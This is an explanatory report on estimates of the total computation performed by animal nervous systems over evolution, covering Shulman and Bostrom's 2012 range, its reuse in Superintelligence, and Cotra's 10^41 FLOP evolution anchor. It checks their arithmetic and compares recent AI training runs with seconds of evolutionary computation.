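# Estimating the total computation performed by animal nervous systems over evolutionary history

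## What the tally adds up, and in what units

Animals have had nervous systems for more than half a billion years. Several authors have tried to estimate the total computation those nervous systems have performed, from the simple nerve nets of the first jellyfish-like animals to the human brain. They express the total as a number of elementary arithmetic steps on a digital computer. The best-known estimate, about 10^41 steps, comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020).

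Interest in the total comes from an argument about artificial intelligence. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so the neural computation it used might bound the computation needed to search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, considered engineers who rerun evolution on computers with genetic algorithms, programs that breed candidate solutions and keep the best. Such a program has to score every candidate, which is usually the most computationally demanding part of the run. To score a candidate mind, it would plausibly have to simulate that mind's development, learning and thinking, so they counted neurons rather than organisms. Cotra needed the total to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, which is powerful enough to transform the world economy. One hypothesis in that forecast,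 called the evolution anchor, is that training such a model takes about as much computation as all animal brains performed over evolution.

### Neurons, synapses and FLOP

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the standard picture. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other cells. When the voltage across the neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, where a spike can release chemicals that push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. The size of that push is the synapse's weight, which changes with experience.

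Animals differ enormously in how many neurons and synapses they have. Sponges have no neurons, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists four to six for a minute parasite, *Intoshia variabili*. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 7,500 synapses. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.

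The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer holds in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs 10^18 FLOP. Older texts write the rate as FLOPS, which is easy to misread as the plural of FLOP. A year contains about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so anyone who mistakes a total for the speed of a machine that must finish within a year is wrong by a factor of 30 million. Shulman and Bostrom stated their evolutionary estimate as such a speed, while Cotra stated a total.

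An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents, so 10^25 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds is 10^41 FLOP. When numbers this large are added, the sum is usually close to the larger one. For example, adding 10^22 to 10^25 increases it by only 0.1%. A tally over many kinds of animal therefore tends to depend mostly on the one or two kinds with the biggest contributions, and a factor of two in any one input hardly matters.

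### The general formula

At a given moment *t*, some number of animals of group *g* are alive. Call this standing population N(g, t), and call the average computation rate of one such animal r(g, t), in FLOP/s. The total is then

total FLOP = ∫ [ Σ N(g, t) × r(g, t) ] dt

The sum over all animal groups gives the computation rate of all animals alive at one instant. Integrating that rate over time, from the first neurons to the evolution of humans, gives the total computation.

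The formula has no term for how long an animal lives, even though a tortoise's brain does far more computation in its lifetime than a mayfly's. This report's own derivation shows why the term drops out. Suppose B animals of a group are born each second, each lives L seconds on average, and each computes at r FLOP/s.

1. One life contributes L × r FLOP.
2. The births of one second therefore contribute B × L × r FLOP over their lives.
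3. In a population that neither grows nor shrinks, the number alive at once is N = B × L. (A shop that ten customers enter every hour, each staying half an hour, has five customers inside on average.)
4. Substituting N for B × L leaves N × r, the term in the formula.

Adding up the number of animals alive in each second of history already accounts for how long each animal lived, even if the population changes. This can be shown with a grid that has a row for every animal that ever lived, a column for every second of history, and a mark wherever that animal was alive in that second. Each row total is one animal's lifespan in seconds, and each column total is the population in that second. The sum of all lifespans therefore equals the sum of all standing populations, because both count the same marks.

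An estimate of total FLOP that starts from the number of animals ever born also needs their average lifespan. Shulman and Bostrom mention one such count, a very rough guess by Baum from 2004 that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. The value of r must be an average over the animals alive at a given time, including the young. If most of the worms in a census are larvae, and larvae have fewer neurons than adults, then a figure for the adult worm is too high.

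### The three-factor shortcut

Nobody has population figures for every group at every date. Cotra starts from a two-part product, the time since the first neurons multiplied by the computation going on at a given moment, and then splits the second part into an average population and the FLOP/s of an "average ancestor":

total FLOP ≈ time × average population × average FLOP/s per animal

The product equals the integral exactly if the average population is the mean number of animals alive over the whole period, and the average FLOP/s weights each kind of animal by its numbers and by how long it has existed.

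In practice, an estimator gets the averages by choosing a typical animal and using a modern census. Cotra chooses a nematode, a small worm in the same phylum as *C. elegans*. That choice is safe only if rarer animals with bigger brains add little to the sum, which their rarity alone does not guarantee. A group 10,000 times scarcer than nematodes, with brains that compute 100,000 times faster, would contribute ten times as much. The estimator also has to assume that the modern census is representative of hundreds of millions of years. Cotra thinks it likely that the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has stayed similar over that time.

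### What it means to give a brain a FLOP/s figure

A FLOP/s figure for a brain is the computing speed needed to run a computer model that somebody judges good enough to reproduce what the brain does. Brains do no floating-point arithmetic, and Carlsmith says explicitly that such estimates do not require them to do anything resembling it. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge to study is made of steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, the builder may learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not the smallest number that would do. The builder also can't say how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to without saying more about the purpose of the comparison. Carlsmith accordingly looks for a FLOP/s figure sufficient to match the brain's performance on tasks, and does not claim to find a unique equivalent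 or a minimum.

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes that arrive at each synapse per second and the FLOP needed to represent the effect of one spike. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. For the human brain, Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s for synaptic transmission. After allowing for learning and for the computation that determines when each neuron fires, Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough.

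Every number in that recipe after the synapse count and the spike rate is a modelling choice. Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate, which Carlsmith discusses, assigns 40 FLOP per spike to the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds. Other modellers recalculate each neuron's state at short, fixed intervals, whether or not it spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which tracks only a voltage that builds up and drains away, requires 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium ions through the membrane, requires from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond. Dividing the neuron into compartments to capture what happens in its branches multiplies the computation again.

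Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid out the full spread for one human brain in a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford. For successive levels of detail they multiplied the number of parts by the FLOP per update and the updates per second. Some of their levels:

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s for one human brain |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
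| Spikes of single neurons and the state of each synapse | 10^18 |
| Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10^22 |
| The same, plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 |
| The same, plus proteins and gene expression | 10^26 |
| The position and behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

These rough estimates for a single brain span 28 orders of magnitude. Carlsmith points out that the 10^18 figure looks inconsistent with the method, since 10^15 connections, each using 10 FLOP per update and updating 1,000 times a second, would give 10^19. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected that a faithful copy of a brain would need a level between the 10^18 and 10^25 ones.

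A coarse model can be good enough if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that events at a larger scale do not depend on the fine detail beneath them. Computers have it, so a programmer can reproduce the logic of an old machine exactly without simulating the currents in its circuits. We don't yet know whether brains have it, or at which level. Seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the hardware needs of brain emulation as "radically uncertain", chiefly because nobody knows how much biological detail is necessary. Those needs also depend on the goal. Carlsmith asks only for a model that turns the same inputs into equally good outputs, whereas brain emulation as Zanichelli and colleagues define it must also reproduce the internal causes, which may well take more computation.

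The number of nematodes alive 300 million years ago (N) has a definite value, even if nobody will ever know it, but a nematode's FLOP/s (r) depends partly on biology and partly on the estimator's choice of model. A meaningful sum therefore has to apply the same standard to worms and whales. Counting in neuron-years partly avoids this problem. One neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year, so the count needs no assumption about FLOP, but it treats all neurons alike, regardless of how many synapses they have or how often they fire.

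### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a lake exists for 1,000 years, or about 3 × 10^10 seconds. It holds a billion worms at any time and, for the last 500 years, 100,000 fish as well.

| | Worms | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at once | 10^9 | 10^5 |
| FLOP/s per animal | 10^3 | 10^8 |
| FLOP/s for the group | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Seconds present | 3 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^10 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^23 |

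The lake's total is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Worms outnumber fish ten thousand to one, yet the fish perform five sixths of the computation.

With a worm as the typical animal, the shortcut gives 3 × 10^10 seconds × 10^9 animals × 10^3 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a sixth of the correct total. Weighting the two species equally gives an average of about 5 × 10^7 FLOP/s per animal and a total of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 8,000 times too high. The average that gives the correct total is about 6,000 FLOP/s, although no animal in the lake computes at that rate.

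Lifespan does not affect the total. If a worm lives a tenth of a year, 10^13 worms hatch over the lake's history and each performs 3 × 10^9 FLOP. If it lives ten years, only 10^11 hatch and each performs 3 × 10^11. Both products come to 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The choice of model, however, can change the total greatly. If the estimator decides that describing neurons takes a thousand times as much computation, the total for the same worms and fish rises to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

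## The 2012 estimate by Shulman and Bostrom and its reuse in Superintelligence

Shulman and Bostrom's calculation takes up about two pages of their paper. It tests the premise that engineers will soon have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, the natural selection that produced human intelligence. The paper is mostly about a different problem, which is that observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet however rarely it evolves elsewhere.

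Shulman and Bostrom start by leaving out most of evolution. Engineers can run computers on electricity, so they don't need to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy, even though much of natural selection may have acted on that chemistry. If the key insights for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, less than a billion years of evolution is relevant, and far fewer organisms are. They put the number of insects in the world at 10^19, compared with 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus). They note that Baum disagrees about the starting point, arguing that some developments relevant to AI came earlier, in the organisation of the genome.

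### Counting the neurons

Because scoring a candidate mind would probably mean simulating its brain, they need a number of neurons. They begin with insects, which dominate the biomass of land animals; ants alone make up an estimated 15–20% of it. The figure of 10^19 insects comes from a 1952 publication by Sabrosky. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately err on the high side and give every insect as many neurons as a fruit fly:

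10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons

They then add an order of magnitude for "aquatic copepods, birds, reptiles, mammals, etc.", which brings the total to 10^25. (Copepods are tiny crustaceans.) Humans add very little to this total. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, so there were fewer than 10^18 human neurons in all.

The first step probably overstates the number of insect neurons. If a typical insect has 3,000 neurons, the fruit-fly figure is about 30 times too high. The second step, an allowance for all other animals, is harder to judge because the paper gives no population figures for them. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 implies that these animals together have nine times as many neurons as all insects. The list also omits nematodes, the worms that Cotra later chose as the typical animal.

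### What one neuron costs

The next input is the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second. Shulman and Bostrom take their figures from the 2008 brain emulation roadmap, and the figures span about ten orders of magnitude.

An "extremely simple" neuron model uses about 1,000 FLOP/s, or one operation per millisecond. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which is also a simple model, requires at least four times as much.

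The Hodgkin–Huxley model costs 1,200,000 FLOP/s. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published it in 1952, after measuring electrical currents in the giant axon of the squid. The model treats the cell membrane as an electrical circuit:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the incoming current. The other three terms are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each is a maximum conductance g, multiplied by the fraction of channels open and by the difference between V and the voltage E at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe the channels' gates. Each has its own equation, with opening and closing rates that depend on V.

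The equations produce spikes without a separate rule for when to fire. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. A moment later the sodium channels shut and the potassium channels open, which brings the voltage back down. To simulate this level of detail, a computer has to update four linked quantities in very short time steps, which takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond.

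The basic Hodgkin–Huxley model gives the whole neuron a single voltage. Shulman and Bostrom add three to four orders of magnitude for a multicompartment model, in which each segment of the neuron's branches has its own voltage. The table in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap is consistent with the upper figure, since it assumes 10^15 compartments for 10^11 human neurons, or 10,000 per neuron. For models that track only whole groups of neurons, Shulman and Bostrom subtract two to three orders of magnitude from the simple model's figure, which leaves 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

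These figures cover the neuron itself and seem to leave out most of the computation at its synapses. According to the roadmap, the main computational load scales with the number of synapses or compartments, because they are the most numerous parts. The roadmap's estimate for a human brain of spiking neurons is 10^18 FLOP/s, or 10^7 per neuron, which is 10,000 times the figure for Shulman and Bostrom's simple model. The difference should be smaller for small animals, since the roadmap assumes 10,000 synapses per human neuron, whereas *C. elegans* has about 25. Open Philanthropy's summary of Carlsmith's work gives a best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain. With 10^11 neurons, that is 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, which is between the figures for the simple model and Hodgkin–Huxley.

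### From neurons to a speed

Shulman and Bostrom allow the computer one year to simulate a billion years of evolution, so it has to run a billion times faster than real time. They multiply the number of neurons by the FLOPS needed to simulate each one and by this speed-up, and estimate that the computer would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS.

The range of 10^31 to 10^44 is a speed sustained for a year, not a total. But a page later Shulman and Bostrom describe the same range as pertaining to "the number of neural computations that have been performed in our evolutionary past", so a reader who takes the figures from that sentence will mistake them for a total.

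Shulman and Bostrom don't show the multiplication, so this report calculated the right-hand column below from their inputs, as 10^25 neurons × computation per neuron × 10^9.

| Type of model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Extremely simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 |
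| Multicompartment | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 |

The upper end agrees with the published figure. The lower end does not:

1. The cheapest model costs 1,000 FLOP/s less three orders of magnitude, which is 1 FLOP/s per neuron.
2. All 10^25 neurons therefore need 10^25 FLOP/s in real time.
3. Running a billion times faster takes 10^34 FLOP/s.

The published lower end is 10^31, a thousand times less. With 10^25 neurons, that figure allows only 0.001 FLOP/s per neuron, or about one operation every 17 minutes. Every model on the list requires far more computation than that.

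Shulman and Bostrom do not explain the 10^31 figure, but two simple calculations produce it exactly. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice. Or they may have based the lower end on smaller brains. If they counted only 10^19 insects with 1,000 neurons each, the total would be 10^22 neurons, which would need 10^31 FLOP/s at 1 FLOP/s per neuron and a billionfold speed-up. The second calculation would be a reasonable low estimate, given their remark about the smaller insects, but they state that the range is for 10^25 neurons. With the stated inputs, the range is 10^34 to 10^44, which spans ten orders of magnitude instead of thirteen.

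Nearly all of this requirement comes from the number of animals and the length of time, since simulating a single insect is no longer hard. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one GPU can simulate an insect-scale nervous system. Simulating a fruit fly's nervous system with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons takes about 10^11 FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of the 10^14 peak that Open Philanthropy lists for a V100, a GPU costing about $10,000. The computation in the table's Hodgkin–Huxley row would take about 10^26 V100s.

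### The version in Superintelligence

Two years later, Bostrom (2014) brought the calculation to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence*, reprinting it almost word for word in a box titled "What would it take to recapitulate evolution?". The box uses the same number of insects, fruit-fly brains, extra order of magnitude, computation per neuron and one-year run, and it gives the same range, including the lower end of 10^31.

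The clearest change is the supercomputer used for comparison. The 2012 paper compares the requirement with Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world at 10^16 FLOPS, while the book uses China's Tianhe-2, the fastest as of September 2013 at 3.39 × 10^16 FLOPS. Bostrom also dropped the phrase about the number of neural computations in our evolutionary past, so the box is less likely to mislead readers about the unit. He moved a discussion of simulated bodies and environments from the main text to an endnote.

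The surrounding chapter uses the number for a more modest purpose. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had argued in 1976 that evolution's success should give engineers "great confidence" that they can soon match it. Bostrom replies that evolution at best sets an upper bound on how hard intelligence is to design, and that this bound could be far above what engineers can do.

### A century of Moore's law

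Both versions contain the claim that even a century of continued Moore's law would not close the gap. Moore's law strictly refers to the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but here it means the general growth in computing speed. Shulman and Bostrom assume that ordinary computers take about 6.7 years to become ten times faster.

At that pace, by this report's calculation, computing power would grow by 100 / 6.7 = 14.9 orders of magnitude in a century. The K computer's successor would run at about 8 × 10^30 FLOP/s, just short of the published lower end, while Tianhe-2's would exceed it at about 3 × 10^31. The sentence in the book is therefore wrong at the lower end of the book's own range. If the lower end is corrected to 10^34, the sentence is correct, and closing the gap would take about 17 more years for the model needing the least computation and 84 more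 for the most detailed.

The claim depends much more on the choice of trend. The calculation starts from the fastest supercomputer but applies the growth rate of commodity machines. The roadmap gives a separate figure for supercomputer power, 3.9 years per order of magnitude. A century of growth at that rate would add nearly 26 orders of magnitude to Tianhe-2's speed, reaching about 10^42 FLOP/s, enough for every model in the table except the multicompartment ones. The slower commodity rate was a better guide to the next few years. Open Philanthropy gives about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer of 2020, which is twelve times Tianhe-2's speed after about seven years.

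Shulman and Bostrom expected more machines, specialised hardware or longer runs to add only a few more orders of magnitude. They concluded that the computing power needed for a straightforward simulation was "severely out of reach".

### How much an engineer could save

Researchers would not have to copy evolution so faithfully, and Shulman and Bostrom list many ways in which it is inefficient as a search for intelligence. Natural selection does not specifically favor intelligence. A better brain uses more energy and may take longer to mature, and when most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Much selection comes from contests unrelated to intelligence, such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It also gets stuck on designs that no small change can improve, whereas an engineer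 would notice the problem and could set intelligence tests that get harder more gradually.

Scoring a creature's abilities with a good test might also take far fewer operations than simulating everything its brain does in its lifetime.

The estimate could be too low, because it covers only brains and not the environment they evolve in. A sceptic might insist that intelligence will evolve only in a realistic world. Simulating one down to its smallest particles would be hopeless, and robots in the real world would be limited to its pace, so repeating important steps might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think such pessimism is probably unfounded, because an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would plausibly work better than a copy of nature. The roadmap puts a convincing environment for one emulated human at several hundred trillion FLOP/s, a tiny fraction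 of what emulating the brain takes. But a fruit-fly brain of simple neurons takes only 10^8 FLOP/s, so even a fairly crude environment could take more computation than the fly's brain.

Shulman and Bostrom find it plausible that an engineer could trim "many orders of magnitude" from the requirement, but they have no basis for saying whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and their plan might need as many as 30. Applied to the corrected range, savings of 5 orders leave 10^29 to 10^39 FLOP/s, still far beyond any computer. Savings of 25 leave 10^9 to 10^19 FLOP/s, and at the low end a single V100 at its peak speed would finish the year's work in about five minutes. Because the estimate allows both outcomes, it can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Bostrom accepts this in the book, where he calls the result "disappointingly indeterminate" and says that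 evolutionary arguments of this kind, without further elaboration, cannot meaningfully constrain expectations about how difficult human-level AI is or when it will arrive.

In an online discussion of the book, *Superintelligence reading group 3 AI and uploads*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to narrow the savings down. Christiano quoted the requirement as 10^30 to 10^40 "FLOPSyears", which is the right unit, but the top end is 10,000 times lower than Bostrom's. Christiano guessed that success would be worth at least $500 billion, enough to rent about 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, and so put the shortfall at 10 to 20 orders of magnitude. The range of 10^34 to 10^44 would make it 14 to 24. Christiano suggested that gradient descent might save ten orders of magnitude, because it calculates how every adjustable number in a neural network should change to reduce the network's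 errors, whereas evolution has to try out random changes. Judging a human-like candidate in a well-designed hour, instead of waiting for a lifetime's results, might save another five.

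## The 2020 biological anchors estimate of 10^41 FLOP

Shulman and Bostrom's range was too wide to use in a forecast. Eight years later, Cotra needed a usable number, and estimated that animal nervous systems had performed 10^41 FLOP over evolutionary history. She was asking how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and considered six hypotheses.

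The evolution anchor requires the most computation of the six. It assumes that a transformative model needs some ability that natural selection shaped over a long time, such as learning from a few examples, and that engineers' methods are no better at producing that ability than natural selection was. Developers would then need about as much computation as it would take to evolve a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons into something intelligent.

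### How Cotra reaches the total

The calculation takes up about a page and has five steps.

1. Virtually all animals have neurons, so Cotra places the first nervous systems at about the time when animals split off from other organisms with complex cells. TimeTree, an online database of such dates, puts the split at about 6 × 10^8 years ago. She writes this as 10^16 seconds.
2. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today. She takes the middle figure, 10^21, as the average population.
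3. Each nematode performs about 10^4 FLOP/s.
4. All nematodes together therefore perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s.
5. Over the whole period, that comes to 10^16 × 10^25 = 10^41 FLOP.

Her only support for the 10^4 FLOP/s in step 3 is a footnote saying that *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses. That works out to a little over one FLOP per synapse per second. Her estimate for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, gives a roughly similar rate of one to ten.

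The population figures come from a blog post that estimates how many wild animals of each kind are alive. Cotra concluded from it that animals with very few neurons and animals with the largest brains now perform roughly equal amounts of computation. She uses humans as her example of large-brained animals. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 7 × 10^9 people together perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, 70% of the nematodes' figure. But humans became numerous only recently, so she chose the nematode as her "average ancestor".

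By this report's calculation, Shulman and Bostrom's pre-agricultural population of 10^7 people would have performed 10^7 × 10^15 × 10^13 = 10^35 FLOP over 300,000 years (about 10^13 seconds), or a millionth of the total. The same argument does not rule out a large contribution from fish or insects, which have existed for hundreds of millions of years.

### Loose joints in the arithmetic

Several of the numbers are not quite consistent. 6 × 10^8 years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, nearly twice the figure that Cotra uses. A few lines later she refers to "~1 billion years of evolutionary history", which would be 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. When she compares evolution with a modern training run, she estimates that our ancestors performed 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s instead of 10^25.

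This report calculated what each variant does to the total, changing one input at a time:

| Version | Seconds | FLOP/s | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10^16 | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| 600 million years, converted exactly | 1.9 × 10^16 | 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^41 |
| A billion years | 3.2 × 10^16 | 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^41 |
| The lower rate from the later passage | 10^16 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^40 |
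| 10^20 nematodes | 10^16 | 10^24 | 10^40 |
| 10^22 nematodes | 10^16 | 10^26 | 10^42 |

The billion years and the lower rate may both be left over from an earlier version of the calculation, since 3.2 × 10^16 seconds at 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s gives 9.6 × 10^40 FLOP, very close to 10^41. These slips change the total by a factor of about three at most, whereas the range for the number of nematodes alone spans a factor of 100.

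More seriously, Cotra never adds the groups together. She notes that the 10^25 FLOP/s figure leaves out other animals with no more neurons than nematodes, and she makes no allowance for insects, fish or anything else between a worm and a human. If small and large animals contribute about equally, as she took the blog post to imply, a total that counts only nematodes is too low by at least a factor of two.

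The wording is also imprecise about which animals' computation counts. The hypothesis refers to "all animal brains", but the calculation is about an average ancestor, and most nematodes that ever lived were not ancestors of humans.

### From a total to a forecast

Cotra then needed a probability distribution for the computation developers would require. She first turned the 10^41 estimate into a distribution that reflected her uncertainty about the length of the period, the computation performed by one nematode and the average population. It also allowed for artificial neural networks being better or worse designed than brains. She said she had not investigated these estimates very thoroughly and that more research could easily improve them.

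She then multiplied the result by a skewed log-normal distribution representing how developers might compare with natural selection. In an ordinary log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so a value ten times the median is as likely as a value one-tenth of it. Hers has a median factor of one, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, and a longer tail on the low side. She thus gives developers an even chance of succeeding with no more computation than evolution used, and a substantial chance of succeeding with far less.

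Without the skew, a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude would put about two thirds of the probability between 10^36 and 10^46 FLOP, even if the evolutionary total were known exactly. A factor-of-three error in the number of seconds is negligible compared with that spread.

Cotra describes her distribution for the evolutionary total as centred exactly on the 10^41 anchor, which is hard to reconcile with her estimate of the computing speed a transformative model would need. She expects such a model to need about ten times the human brain's speed, because she thinks the artificial designs of 2020 were probably worse than the brain's. If she applied the same penalty to the evolutionary total, the middle of the distribution should be near 10^42.

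### Why Cotra did not shift it lower

Cotra thought developers could improve on evolution fairly easily. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals its habitat can feed, not on saving computation, so populations were probably far larger than a search for intelligence needs. Like Shulman and Bostrom, she thought a designed environment could test for the desired behaviour better than survival does, since survival depends partly on luck.

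By that reasoning, the distribution should have been centred below 10^41 FLOP. Cotra did adjust her lifetime anchor, which starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs in about its first 32 years, moving the median up by a factor of about 1,000. She gave four reasons for not adjusting the evolution anchor.

She wanted to keep the report simple, and she had "spent the least time thinking about" this hypothesis. She might also have underestimated what evolution did, for instance by leaving out the precursors of neurons and the computation needed to simulate early animals' DNA. She considered leaving the distribution where it was an "easy fudge" to make up for that.

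Another reason not to lower the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude is that it would then have fallen below the estimate for the long-horizon neural network hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, developers train a brain-sized or somewhat larger model on tasks where it takes months or years to find out how well the model did. Its median is around 10^38 FLOP, only about three orders of magnitude below the evolutionary total. An evolution anchor below that estimate would have been odd, because anyone who believes in the evolution anchor thinks that developers' training methods work less well than they would under the long-horizon hypothesis.

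Finally, she expected some machine learning researchers to argue that developers would need substantially more computation than all animal brains had performed. She disagreed with them but wanted to give their view real weight in the distribution.

These reasons mostly concern keeping the forecast balanced. Only the one about precursors and DNA bears on how much computation evolution performed, and Cotra did not try to quantify it. The 10^41 figure is therefore best read as a quick calculation that she left uncorrected because she believed some of its known errors made it too high and others made it too low.

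### A weight of 10%

Cotra combined the six hypotheses by giving each a probability:

| Hypothesis | Basis for the training requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | Computation of one human brain from birth to about age 32 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome anchor | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8 | 10% |
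| Medium-horizon neural network | Feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | Computation of all animal brains over evolution | 10% |
| More than any of these | None | 10% |

The evolution anchor's 10% is the difference between two other probabilities. She put the chance that the long-horizon requirement or less computation would be enough at 80%, and the chance that the evolution anchor or less would be enough at 90%. She considered 25% a defensible probability that developers would need more than evolution's computation, but did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

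Part of her confidence came from the size of the number, which in 2020 was almost twenty orders of magnitude more computation than anyone could reasonably afford. With that much computation, developers could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than the models of the time, on far more data than existing trends suggested it would need. She doubted that even experts could be confident that such a run would fail, since hardly any of them had considered training at that scale.

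The figure matters more to some readers than its weight in Cotra's report implies. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), the forecaster Nuño Sempere called the bound personally important because he accepted that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans. He objected that the calculation, like Shulman and Bostrom's, leaves out the animals' environment. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the post, replied that Cotra may not have had a rerun in mind at all. A claim that developers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection can be true even if nobody simulates any animals. On that interpretation, 10^41 is a rough guess at the computation needed for training, with no guarantee that using that much would work.

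### Training runs as seconds of evolution

Cotra compared the evolution anchor with AlphaStar, a system the AI company DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, to show that the anchor is probably too high. The training run took about 10^23 FLOP, the most used for any model of 2019. Our ancestors, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, performed that much computation in a thirtieth of a second. She argued that if developers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which biologists believe were tiny jellyfish-like creatures.

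The comparison is a little unfair because no animal can reproduce in a thirtieth of a second, so evolution has no time to act. A fairer version spreads the same computation over fewer animals and a longer time. By this report's own calculation, one nematode at 10^4 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^11 FLOP in a year, so 10^23 FLOP would cover 300 million worms for a thousand years. Natural selection could change a population of worms in that time, but nobody would expect it to produce a competent StarCraft player. Her argument therefore still holds, at least for skills as narrow as playing one game.

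Training runs have since grown about ten-thousandfold. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 additions and multiplications, more than 50 million times as many as GPT-1 needed in 2018. The previous largest run was for xAI's Grok 4, which the research institute Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. These figures are estimates because the large AI companies do not publish the details. The right-hand column below is this report's calculation and uses Cotra's main figure of 10^25 FLOP/s for evolution.

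| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Equivalent time in evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 2 millionths of a second |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10^23 | 0.01 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 0.3 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 seconds |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | just under 100 seconds |

Training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. A population of about three billion nematodes would perform the same amount of computation in a million years.

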